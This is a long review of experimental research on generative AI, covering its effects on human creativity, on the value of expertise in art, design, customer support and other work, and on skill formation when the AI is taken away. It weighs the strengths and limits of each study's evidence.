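*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 28 studies with 8,214 participants. On average, people with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creative tasks than people without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 61% of people without it. AI working alone did about as well as people alone. People's ideas were less diverse when they used AI, by 0.86 standard deviations, a much larger effect than the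 gain in quality.

An average gain of 0.27 could mean that everyone gained 0.27, or that the weaker half gained 0.54 and the stronger half nothing. Holzner and colleagues compared laypeople with participants from business and academia, but people from business aren't necessarily experts at the creative task in a given experiment. In many of the studies, participants had to think of new uses for everyday objects or ideas for products, and it isn't obvious who the experts at those tasks would be. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average covers models up to about GPT-4o.

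Later work suggests that the results depend on how people and AI share the work. *Sequential Human-AI Collaboration Impairs Narrative Creativity in University Students* reports a randomised trial in which 112 students wrote stories in two stages. Those who took turns with AI wrote less creative stories than those who worked alone, whether the AI came first or second. Students who worked in parallel with AI did no better than those who worked without it. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) split story writing into planning, writing, reviewing and revising, and gave a person one of these jobs while AI did the rest. The person's job affected the balance between how creative the stories were and how much they differed from one another.

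The value of expertise in work with AI therefore probably varies by task, even within fiction. A practised writer might add a lot when planning a story and very little when correcting an AI draft, or the reverse. Neither of these experiments compared experts with novices, but three experiments on visual art examined differences in skill.

### Artists, designers and illustrators

*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 professional artists with 49 laypeople. The artists had worked in visual art for 22 years on average, and 47 of them had a master's degree or a doctorate. Eisenmann and colleagues recruited laypeople with the same levels of education and the same proportion of native English speakers. Matching education separates expertise from schooling, which Huang and colleagues think AI rewards.

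Each participant saw a picture and had two minutes to write a prompt of up to 30 words for an image generator. In four trials, participants tried to copy the picture as closely as possible, and in another four they tried to produce something as different as possible, starting from a few fixed words. Software then scored how similar each new image was to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical.

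The artists did slightly better than the laypeople at both the copying task and the creative task. Their copies scored around 0.9, about 0.03 higher than the laypeople's. In the creative task, their images were about 0.02 further from the original. Being an artist explained about 3% of the variation in the copying scores and 1% in the creative scores. When the generator produced four versions of an image, artists were no better at picking the most suitable one, though the four were usually too similar for the choice to matter much.

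Expertise still helped when people used AI, and neither schooling nor experience with AI explains the advantage. But everyone in the experiment used AI, so it can't show how much AI changed that advantage. AI probably reduced it a lot. Eisenmann and colleagues cite research in which art students copied pictures by hand better than other students did, and a professional drawing by hand would surely beat most laypeople by more than 0.03 on any such scale.

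The design experiment in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* included a comparison group without AI. In it, 192 students at a university known for its art and design courses each made a poster promoting a rural county. The 84 design students counted as experts and the other 108, from subjects such as marketing, as novices. Everyone spent about ten minutes on ideas, then about 27 minutes turning one of them into a finished poster. The researchers randomly assigned students to have an image generator for the first stage, the second, both or neither. Three design professionals rated the work at each stage from 1 to 7.

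AI helped experts and novices about equally with ideas. Novices who had AI only at the idea stage scored 1.33 points higher for novelty than novices without it, and the gain for experts differed by 0.03 points. Experts and novices benefited differently when AI helped only with the finishing. The table shows how many points that help added to the improvement from first sketch to final poster, compared with students who had no AI.

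| Effect of AI in the finishing stage | Novices | Design students | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.62 | +0.24 | −0.38 |
| Relevance | +0.52 | +0.09 | −0.43 |
| Complexity | +1.01 | +0.21 | −0.80 |
| Time | +1 minute | +13 minutes | +12 minutes |

The differences in the last column are the interactions between AI and expertise, which Huang and colleagues say are negative in writing and music. All three for quality are negative here too, but only those for complexity and time are statistically significant. For novelty and relevance, the gain is clearly above zero for novices but not for design students, which is weaker evidence than a clear difference between them. The estimates are rough because there were only about 20 design students in each group.

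The researchers attribute the result to expertise fixation, the tendency of experts to stick to a familiar method when a better one is available. In studies of chess, strong players who knew a famous five-move checkmate often missed a three-move one on the same board. Designers have a practised way of finishing a poster, and an image generator works differently. Screen recordings from the experiment fit this explanation, showing that design students with AI made an average of 17.5 revisions while finishing their posters, compared with 12.2 for those without it.

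Experts may also have made more revisions because they had higher standards and saw faults in the generated image that novices missed. Raters didn't give the extra work higher creativity scores, but faults in spacing or lettering might not affect a score for novelty. Fixation should fade as designers get used to the tool, but experts who correct real faults will keep revising until the tool stops making them.

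A second study repeated the experiment with 120 working designers and a newer image generator, Midjourney V6.1. AI again helped a great deal with ideas, adding about 2.7 points for novelty. In the finishing stage, it added about 15 minutes to the work and produced no statistically significant gain in quality. The estimated gain in novelty at this stage was 0.60 points, almost the same as the 0.62 for novices in the first study, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because different professionals rated different posters. With 120 people in four groups, the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but the study doesn't rule out a benefit for experts at this stage. Because it included no novices, it also can't show whether experts gained less than novices would have.

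The researchers in the first study recorded each student's grade average, a rough measure of general ability. They controlled for grades but did not examine whether students with better grades gained more from AI, which would have come close to testing Huang and colleagues' claim about general ability.

The third experiment in visual art gave people much more time. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, asked 219 professional and student artists to illustrate two passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. Everyone drew the first illustration without AI. For the second, 168 artists chosen at random could use an image generator and the other 51 could not. At least five experts scored each picture from 0 to 100 without knowing how the artist had made it. They also scored snapshots of the work at 15-minute intervals.

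The average picture reached 53 points after 15 minutes with AI and after an hour without it. Progress with AI then slowed sharply, and from about 60 minutes further work brought no measurable improvement. Among people who used the full 150 minutes, pictures made with AI were no longer clearly better. Most artists responded by stopping sooner. Access to AI cut the average time by 24 minutes and raised average quality by 0.15 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance.

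For 36% of the illustrators, the picture made with AI scored lower than the one made without. Chen and colleagues think most of them deliberately accepted lower quality to save time, since about 83% of them had also spent less time on the picture. This is only weak evidence, because about 73% of those whose scores rose had also spent less time. Scores also vary from one picture to the next, so even if AI had no effect, about half the artists would do worse the second time. The recordings are better evidence of a choice, because they show that artists were more likely to stop when the last 15 minutes had brought little improvement. They did this to a similar degree with and without AI, but AI changed how soon they reached that point.

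Artists' scores on their first illustration predicted their scores on the second less well among those who used AI for the second. In the group without AI, the correlation between the two scores was 0.43, so the first score explained about 18% of the variation in the second. In the group with AI, the correlation was 0.13, and the first score explained about 2%. Artists in the bottom quarter on the first illustration gained most from AI, although the differences between quarters weren't statistically significant.

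Chen and colleagues suggest that AI took over technical work such as drawing, so technique mattered less and creative skill mattered more. The claim about technique is plausible, but a lower correlation doesn't show that creative skill mattered more. It shows that old scores predict new ones less well, without showing what predicts them instead. If conceiving a good picture had become the deciding skill, a separate measure of that skill should predict success with AI, and Chen and colleagues report no such measure. The correlation could also have fallen because AI adds luck, for instance when the same prompt produces a fine image for one person and a dull one for another. And with groups of this size, the difference between 0.43 and 0.13 is only borderline statistically significant.

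### Other explanations for a flatter return

The experiments fairly consistently suggest that expertise matters less when people work with AI, but none provides very strong evidence on its own. The pattern could also reflect how researchers designed and scored the tasks, which differed a good deal between experiments.

| Experiment | What set people apart | Size of the task | Who scored it | Included work without AI |
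|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser | Score on a creativity test | Eight sentences | 600 readers | Yes |
| Eisenmann and colleagues | Professional artist or not | Two minutes per prompt | Software | No |
| *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* (students) | Design student or not | About 37 minutes | Three design professionals | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Score on an earlier picture | Up to 150 minutes | At least five experts per picture | Yes |

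A ceiling in the ratings can't explain the design students' results. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average finished poster scored about 2.5 for novelty and the best scored 6.0, so experts could have scored much higher. Among the illustrators, AI increased the share of high-quality pictures, which it couldn't have done if their ratings had already been at the top of the scale. The quality of the illustrators' work levelled off with AI because of a limit on what they achieved with the tool in the time available, which a client would notice too.

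The shortness of the tasks is harder to dismiss as an explanation. AI can draft all of an eight-sentence story, but a novel also needs a plot that holds together over hundreds of pages and characters who change for a reason. A practised novelist may be much better at that, and an experiment on very short stories can't measure it. In *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?*, An (2025) argues that AI equalises people on simple tasks and rewards expertise on complex ones, where someone has to define the problem, judge the results and keep refining them. This hypothesis has some support from An's observations of one small software team, but no experiment has tested it. The illustrators are a partial counterexample. They had up to two and a half hours, longer than in any of the other experiments, and their earlier scores still hardly predicted how well they did with AI. But an illustration is a single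 picture, and the extra time didn't necessarily make the task more complex. To test An's hypothesis, researchers would have to vary the complexity of the task and keep the people and the tool the same.

Most of this work measures expertise poorly, which tends to hide a change in the return to expertise rather than create a false one. Suppose real experts gain 0.2 points from AI and real novices gain 1.0, a difference of 0.8. If one person in ten is in the wrong group, the supposed experts gain 0.28 on average and the supposed novices 0.92, so the difference shrinks to 0.64. If there were no real difference, random misclassification couldn't produce one. The problem is more serious when a study measures general ability well and expertise badly. Able people often acquire more expertise, so the ability score would pick up some of the effect of expertise. If expertise became more valuable with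 AI, it could then look as though ability had.

Attitudes toward AI also complicate the comparison. In Eisenmann and colleagues' experiment, 27 laypeople made positive comments about AI, but only nine artists did. If professionals dislike the tool and put less effort into using it, the experiment will understate the value of their expertise. The artists still outperformed the laypeople here. When an experiment finds that experts lose some of their advantage, it would help to know how many of them wanted to use AI.

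Lay judges may not see or value what an expert adds. Asano and Bastos found that AI editing made fiction more polished, coherent and accessible, but weakened the style that distinguishes literary fiction. They say AI reduced the variation between stories more than it improved them. A rater who mainly wants a clear and pleasant story would score the edited version higher and give a stylist little credit. Lay judging can't fully explain the results in visual art, because experts rated the posters and illustrations and skill still seemed to count for less. The objection is stronger for fiction. Lay readers' judgments also matter in practice, because ordinary readers buy most books. A writer's skill could lose value with them while keeping it with editors and critics.

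Newer models have since surpassed all the models used in these experiments. The design researchers found a similar pattern with an older and a newer image generator, which suggests that defects in the older one don't fully explain the slow finishing. A generator that lets a designer move one line of text without redrawing the whole poster might still remove much of the delay, and a professional's judgment about where to put the line would then matter more.

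Better models could also reduce the value of general ability. Eisenmann and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same two tasks and let it write the prompts. It copied pictures about as well as the professional artists, and its images in the creative task were on average further from the original than theirs. People still produced the best individual results, and the artists' images were more varied as a group. Writing a good prompt means working out what a picture contains and describing it, which is close to the kind of thinking that Huang and colleagues expect to help people who work with AI. If AI can do that too, both specialists and people with high general ability have less to add.

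## Experiments inside companies

Expertise matters less with AI in customer support, which has some of the best company data, as well as in the laboratory. This suggests that the effect isn't only a result of laboratory tasks being short and unfamiliar. At work, people do the same job for months, their pay may depend on the results, and they have time to learn when to ignore the tool.

### Customer support

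Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people who provided technical support for a large business software company. Most were in the Philippines and used chat to answer questions from small businesses in the US. A chat took about 40 minutes, mostly spent working out what was wrong. An AI tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Workers could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

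The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, because its budget was limited and only two people could train staff to use it. This allowed Brynjolfsson and colleagues to compare how workers' results changed after they got the tool with how results changed over the same months for workers without it. The tool raised the average number of issues resolved per hour by 0.30, or 15%. Less skilled and less experienced workers resolved about 30% more, and the bottom fifth by skill resolved 36% more. The top fifth handled slightly more chats per hour but resolved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

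"Skill" here means a worker's speed, resolution rate and customer ratings over the three months before the tool arrived. This measure mixes general ability with expertise, since a quick thinker and an experienced worker could get the same score. Comparing workers by time in the job helps to separate the two. Among workers of similar measured skill, those in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues per hour with the tool, and those with over a year's experience gained nothing. This is fairly direct evidence that experience lost value. Among workers with equal time in the job, the weaker ones gained more, and differences between equally experienced people probably reflect general ability more than expertise. If so, the regression's interactions of AI with expertise and with ability were both negative, whereas Huang and colleagues expect ability to become more valuable.

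Managers decided who got the tool first, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, avoided this problem by choosing at random which of its support workers got an AI assistant. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the assistant made chats shorter and raised customers' ratings, but that customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. Weaker workers again gained most. Among the top fifth of workers, ratings fell and more customers came back. The comparison is with top workers who had no AI, so it accounts for the tendency of top scorers to slip towards the average.

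Alibaba's support workers handle several chats at once. When the best workers used the assistant, they spent longer away from the chat it had helped with and replied more slowly. More customers also contacted support again within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted a routine that had been working well. The design students who took longer to finish their posters with an image generator may have had a similar problem. Neither case is evidence that experts lost skill.

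The pattern extends to better-paid work. *Harnessing Abundance* (Kalman and Wan, 2026) describes a trial with consultants in which below-average performers improved by 43% and top performers by 17%. Riva and colleagues report that in a trial with patent lawyers, AI improved juniors' drafts more than seniors'.

### How the tool passed on expertise

The developers of the support tool trained it on past chats and gave more weight to those by top performers. Top performers tend to ask more questions before they suggest a solution, for example, which keeps them from solving the wrong problem. The tool could learn such habits without anyone writing them down and suggest them to newcomers during a chat. Workers with two months' experience and the tool performed as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no tool.

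The chats themselves contain some evidence of this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used software to score how similar two sets of chats were, where 1 means identical in meaning. The similarity between strong and weak workers rose from 0.55 without the tool to 0.61 with it, and weak workers changed their writing more than strong workers did. For comparison, even a strong worker's own chats from before and after the tool arrived scored only 0.67, so the rise is larger than it looks. The evidence is only suggestive, because the topics customers asked about could also have changed.

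The tool cut the length of chats by about 10% for the most common topics, 14% for moderately rare ones and 11% for the rarest. Even new workers can handle common problems such as password resets, and the tool had few past chats to learn from for very rare ones. It helped most with problems that the company had seen many times but the individual worker had not. In this job, then, the expertise that lost value was knowledge already in the company's records. An expert who can solve new problems, such as a bug in yesterday's update, still has a skill the tool lacks.

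Later versions of the tool can learn to handle new problems only if someone keeps solving them. The best workers followed more of the tool's suggestions over time, even though the quality of their chats had slipped slightly, so they may have contributed fewer solutions of their own. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that the tool got worse during their study. But they note that top performers now produce training data as well as helping customers, and suggest that companies may need to pay them for it. An expert's skill can therefore remain valuable to the company even when it adds less to the expert's own output.

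### What workers could do during outages

The tool occasionally stopped working for a few minutes or a few hours. During these outages, people who had been using it finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they had it, compared with 10% to 15% faster when it was working. It's hard to see why losing the tool would speed anyone up, so the difference is probably because the outage estimates are rough. Outages were rare, and customers may have asked different questions during them.

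Two other patterns suggest that workers had learned something. After one month with the tool, they were hardly any faster during outages than before they had it, but after three months they were clearly faster. The improvement appeared only among workers who had followed the tool's suggestions closely from the start. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these workers learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers reacted. But workers chose how closely to follow the tool, so people who learn quickly may simply have been more willing to try it.

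The outage results are evidence that workers learned, and that a few months of AI advice need not erode skill. But they cover only speed, because the company's records didn't show whether a given chat solved the problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also divided the results by how closely workers followed suggestions, not by skill. The results therefore can't show whether the best workers, whose quality had slipped with the tool, returned to their old standard without it.

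### Planning and monitoring one's own thinking

Customer-support records don't measure adaptability, which Huang and colleagues think AI rewards. The workplace trial by Sun et al. comes closer. A technology consulting firm in China gave a random half of 250 employees access to ChatGPT for about a week in August 2023. Supervisors, who didn't know about the experiment, then rated each employee's creativity that week on a five-point scale. The average was 4.14 with ChatGPT and 3.05 without. Two outside raters judged the novelty of employees' written suggestions for protecting privacy at work and found a smaller difference, with averages of 3.11 with ChatGPT and 2.78 without.

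Sun et al. measured metacognition by asking employees how often they did things like tracking how well their approach was working. They also asked whether employees had had what they needed to think during the week, such as useful information and the chance to switch between hard and easy tasks. On this second scale, also five points, ChatGPT added 1.01 points for employees one standard deviation above average in metacognition and 0.26, too little to distinguish from zero, for those one standard deviation below.

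The link to creativity is less direct. People who reported more of these resources got higher creativity ratings. Combining the two steps, Sun et al. estimated that the resources accounted for a creative gain of 0.23 points on the supervisors' scale for people high in metacognition and 0.06 for people low in it. The whole gain from ChatGPT was 0.84 points after adjusting for differences between employees and their jobs, so most of it came about in other ways. Employees also answered the questions about resources and metacognition in the same survey at the end of the week, and someone who had enjoyed a productive week might have given high marks on both. ChatGPT doesn't seem to have changed the answers about metacognition much, since these were similar in the two groups.

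Even so, this may be the closest any of these experiments with a comparison group comes to measuring adaptability. Changing an approach that isn't working is part of adapting, and the questionnaire covers it more directly than a reasoning test or a degree does. But it records what people believe about their habits, and nobody observed them adjusting to a new task or tool. Sun et al. also cite research in which a two-and-a-half-hour course improved people's metacognition. If adaptability is this easy to teach, specialists could also gain any advantage it brings.

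### When AI takes the scripted part

In one field experiment, skilled workers gained more from AI than unskilled ones. Temple University's *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* summarises the work of Luo and colleagues at a telemarketing company that sold credit cards. A sale began with a scripted call to find out who might be interested, and then a person tried to sell them the card. A chatbot handled the scripted call for some of the 3,144 prospective customers, chosen at random, and people handled both stages for the rest.

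With the chatbot's help, the 40 salespeople answered 2.33 times as many questions that their script didn't cover, and sales almost doubled. Luo and colleagues treat answering such questions as a form of creativity. *Unleashing Employee Creativity*, an abstract of the research, reports that this effect was stronger for highly skilled employees. In interviews, experts said they used the harder conversations to develop new sales scripts, while beginners found those conversations overwhelming.

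Skill here meant expertise in the same telemarketing task, according to Temple University (2025). The interaction between AI and expertise was therefore positive, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found in fiction and music. Autor and Thompson's model also predicts a positive interaction when a machine takes over an occupation's easiest task.

With only 40 salespeople, a few unusually good or bad ones could strongly affect the comparison between experts and beginners. Skilled salespeople may also be quick thinkers, so part of their advantage could come from general ability. The chatbot did only scripted work. A system that could also handle questions outside the script would be doing the experts' work, and beginners could easily benefit from it more than experts.

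### How far AI can carry an outsider

The experiments so far gave AI to people doing their own jobs. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI lets people do someone else's job. At IG Group, a trading company based in the UK, web analysts write articles about investing for the company's website. The experiment included 12 of these analysts, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists. All had to outline an article and then write it, and the researchers chose at random who could use an AI tool built for the company.

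*Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) gives the average grades with AI, which were based on a marking scheme from IG's head of research.

| Average grade with AI, out of 5 | Outline | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 4.05 | 3.42 |

The marketing specialists matched the analysts at both outlining and writing. The technology specialists matched the analysts at outlining but scored about half a point lower in writing. Everyone was faster with AI, taking an average of 23 minutes instead of 63 for an outline and 22 minutes instead of 87 for an article.

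Vendraminelli and colleagues compared participants who worked with and without AI. They concluded that AI closed more of the gap with the analysts for people from a nearby occupation than for people from a distant one, and more of it in outlining than in writing. They call the point where AI stops helping a "GenAI wall". The wall's position is uncertain because there were only 12 analysts. If half of them had the tool, the average that everyone else had to match came from six people.

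Software developers and data scientists usually have plenty of schooling and practice in reasoning, so this looks like a case where general ability and AI together couldn't replace knowledge of the field. The researchers similarly suggest that marketing staff knew what information to look for and what to do with it. But marketing staff also write for a living. The technology specialists may have been held back less by not knowing about investing than by a lack of practice in writing, a skill useful in many jobs. The experiment would have needed another group, such as experienced writers who knew nothing about finance, to distinguish between these explanations.

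AI evened out people's performance in planning but left a gap in execution, which also doesn't quite fit the idea that AI takes over execution and leaves judgement to people. One explanation is that writing an article with AI is mostly judgement. In 22 minutes, people were probably choosing and correcting sentences more than composing them, and that requires knowing what a good article for investors looks like.

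### Working with AI agents

The tools in these experiments mostly suggested text or followed a script. AI agents can carry out a whole task, including opening files and using software, which raises the question of what the person adds. In *CollabSkill*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 93 US freelancers with an average of 9.6 years in their occupations. The freelancers did tasks from those occupations, such as building a spreadsheet or preparing a travel itinerary, each time with one of five agents chosen at random. Two AI models graded the results out of 100.

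The researchers also had agents do the tasks alone. Workers in the top quarter for skill at collaborating beat the agent working alone in 74% of comparisons, while those in the bottom quarter did so in 27%. On average, people added very little. The 386 sessions with a person averaged 78.6 points, and three of the agents working alone averaged between 77.2 and 79.4. The agents working alone did have some human help, since AI researchers had written their instructions.

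Some of the contrast between 74% and 27% comes from how Shao and colleagues grouped the workers. They assumed that each score was the sum of the agent's skill, the worker's skill and chance, estimated the workers' skills from those scores, and then compared the workers with the highest and lowest estimates. Riva and colleagues call the contrast descriptive for this reason. If workers made no difference and each had four comparisons with the agent, all decided by coin toss, the luckiest quarter of workers would still win about 81% of the time and the unluckiest quarter 19%. Shao and colleagues ranked people by scores rather than wins, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

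Measures that don't come from the scores are more informative. Workers who said beforehand that they were familiar with chatbots had higher estimated skill, with a modest correlation of 0.30. Sessions in which the worker told the agent who the result was for scored 84.7 on average, compared with 68.1 for the others. The number of messages a worker sent made no difference. Telling the agent about the audience could reflect skill with AI or knowing the job well enough to realise that the audience matters.

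Everyone worked in their own occupation, so the study can't show how much field expertise helped. It comes close to measuring adaptability, because workers with a high estimate tended to do well with whichever agent they got. Newer models have already surpassed the early 2026 models that the agents ran on, so beating the agent alone is probably harder now.

### Which part of the job, and how far from it

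Expertise lost value in customer support and gained value in telemarketing, most likely because the AI did different parts of the job. The support tool helped workers find out what was wrong, which is the hard part of technical support, while the telemarketing chatbot had no role in the hard part of sales, persuading someone who has asked an awkward question. If so, the effect depends on whether the AI helps with the stage that requires expertise, regardless of which stage comes first. Like the telemarketing chatbot, Alibaba's assistant worked mainly at the start of a conversation, but that was when the problem was diagnosed, and the later steps followed fairly standard procedures. The best workers therefore had no harder task to spend the saved time on. To test this explanation properly, a company would have to give some workers AI for the easy stage and others AI for the hard one.

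Workers' distance from the field may explain why weak support workers caught up with strong ones while IG's technology specialists couldn't catch up with its analysts. Even the weakest support workers had trained for the job and did it all day, so they were more like the marketing specialists than like a developer writing about investments for the first time.

The regression that tests for a shift can miss this difference because it assumes that an extra standard deviation of expertise is worth the same at every level. In an invented example, an outsider scores 2.0 without AI, a novice in the field 3.0 and an expert 5.0. With AI, they score 3.5, 4.8 and 5.0. The expert's lead over the novice shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.2, but the novice's lead over the outsider grows from 1.0 to 1.3. Comparing only novices and experts would suggest that expertise had lost nearly all its value, even though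 basic knowledge of the field had become slightly more valuable.

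## What workers can do after the AI is taken away

A novice who nearly matches an expert while using AI may have learned a lot from it or nothing. Neither their results with the tool nor records of how people use AI can show which. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that usage records capture people using existing skills far better than people forming new ones. Only a test of retained skill can show atrophy or never-skilling. The customer-support outages came close to such a test, but only for speed.

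### How to read a test without AI

A single unaided score is still hard to interpret. In the invented example below, five people take a test without AI, work for three months with or without it, and take a second test without it. Then they all work without AI for two weeks and take a third test.

| Invented example | Start | After three months | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee who worked without AI | 40 | 60 | 61 |
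| Trainee who worked with AI | 40 | 50 | 51 |
| Expert who worked without AI | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Expert A, who worked with AI | 80 | 74 | 75 |
| Expert B, who worked with AI | 80 | 74 | 80 |

The trainee who used AI improved by 10 points, so they lost nothing, but they would probably have improved by 20 without it. This 10-point shortfall is a partial case of never-skilling, and it is visible only by comparison with the other trainee. Expert A seems to have lost some skill, which is atrophy. Expert B did just as badly after three months but recovered within two weeks, which suggests that B still had the skill but was out of the habit of using it or wasn't trying very hard. A quick recovery doesn't quite rule out atrophy, because people often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. But researchers who stop at the second test can't distinguish A's case from B's.

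Motivation is a particular problem when people are tested immediately after losing the AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people recruited online worked through 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5 for the first 12. The assistant already had the solutions, so people could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had been given the assistant got 57% right and skipped 20%, while those who had never had it got 74% right and skipped 11%.

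Part of that gap came from how the researchers selected people for the analysis. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass this filter by copying from the assistant. The second experiment screened people with a short test before the assistant appeared, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The skipping rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The third experiment, on reading comprehension, had results in the same direction.

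The lower scores after the AI was taken away are very unlikely to reflect lost skill, because adults don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. Nobody's pay depended on right answers, and people who had just been getting answers from the AI may not have felt like working out the last three themselves. In the second experiment, the people who had had AI got about 79% of the problems they attempted right, and the others about 83%, so skipping may account for a third of the gap in overall scores. Careless attempts could account for more. The comparison group had also just done 11 problems on their own and seen the solution after each mistake, so part of the gap may come from their improvement rather than a decline in the AI group.

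People who said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers got 65% of the final problems right. Those who said they had asked for hints or clarification got 76%, about the same as the comparison group, who never had AI. Another 37 people had the assistant but said they didn't use it, and they got 89% right, 12 points more than the comparison group. Both groups had worked without help, so the difference probably reflects the kind of person who ignores an assistant. Differences between people could also explain the 11-point gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers, so that gap doesn't establish that asking for answers does more harm.

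### Learners

The same caution applies to the trial in which Anthropic had 52 software developers learn Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. Most were junior, and all had used Python at least once a week for over a year. The researchers told everyone that a quiz would follow but encouraged them to work fast. Developers with the AI assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz, against 67% for those without it. They finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

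The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked developers to find and diagnose errors in code. The researchers attribute this to practice: people coding by hand ran into more errors, many involving the concepts in the quiz, and had to resolve them. If so, the AI removed the most instructive part of the task by helping developers avoid errors.

From screen recordings, the researchers sorted the developers with AI into six groups.

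| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
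| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

Even with the better ways of using the assistant, the 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly what the developers without AI scored. The 86% comes from two people. The researchers didn't assign these patterns of use, so developers who asked about concepts may have been more curious or understood this kind of programming better to begin with. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't establish a causal link.

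Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning people to different kinds of tool. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. While practising maths, some had a chatbot that would give answers and others had a tutor that pushed them to work through the problem. Practice scores rose by 48% with the chatbot and by 127% with the tutor. In an exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI, and the tutor group did about as well as those students. The design of the tool therefore matters. But the tutor group's large gains in practice led to no measurable advantage in the exam, so the tutor's hints seem to have prevented a loss without adding any skill.

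Other AI tutors have done better. Riva and colleagues describe a trial in which 194 physics undergraduates learned more, in less time, from an AI tutor than from a class. Both were designed to make students work things out actively. The tests came straight after each lesson, so they don't show how long the advantage lasted.

Even an ordinary chatbot can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a short essay on it. Some could use AI, and about 70% of those did. Everyone then took a test without AI. The students without access averaged 56.3%, and those with access scored 7.2 points higher, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later the difference was still 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. The students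 who had been given access also wrote better essays that week without AI, by 0.24 standard deviations.

The developers also had 35 minutes but got the opposite result. One likely reason is that AI replaced a different part of the work. The students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, and reading is good preparation for a test of facts and concepts. The developers with AI missed out on fixing errors, which would have helped prepare them for questions about errors. The instruction to work fast may have made this worse.

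Contractor and Reyes also found that students who had AI write for them handed in better essays at first but had no such advantage a week later. But this group was only about 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten students, and they too had chosen how to use it.

The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with the researcher Daniel Schwarcz, describes another favourable case. In a randomised trial, law students who used AI early in a piece of legal work did better later, after they had lost access to the AI. The result surprised the researchers.

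### Patent lawyers, junior and senior

Student quizzes are quite different from professional work. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) tested 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms over three months. A patent's claims define what it protects, so one careless word can reduce the client's protection. Lawyers need years of supervised practice to write good claims.

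*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the trial, reports that researchers randomly chose 90 of the 133 patent lawyers to receive an AI drafting tool and left the other 43 to work as before. The tool could rewrite passages, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies. Lawyers with the tool wrote drafts that were 0.34 standard deviations better after ten days and 0.38 better after 90 days. Juniors (those with less than seven years' experience) gained more than seniors.

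At the end, all the lawyers had to correct a fictional patent draft full of errors without AI. Seniors who had spent three months with the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who hadn't. Among juniors there was no average difference, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that those who had used AI had both more high scores and more low ones. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor says AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". He thinks only lawyers who already understood the work well could build on what the tool offered them. This is plausible, because a senior who reads a suggested claim can see what's wrong with it and why, and so gets some practice, while a junior may just accept it.

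The evidence about juniors is thin, though. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that 91 of the 133 lawyers completed every task. Park reports that only 24 of those who did the unaided task were juniors, seven of them from the group without AI. By a rough calculation, groups of 17 and seven give a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations either way. The trial might well have missed a gain or loss among juniors as large as the seniors' gain.

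Juniors who had used AI corrected the draft about as well, on average, as juniors who hadn't, so the result isn't a loss, even taken at face value. If seniors improve and juniors do as well as they would have without AI, the gap between them grows even though no one has lost skill or failed to acquire it.

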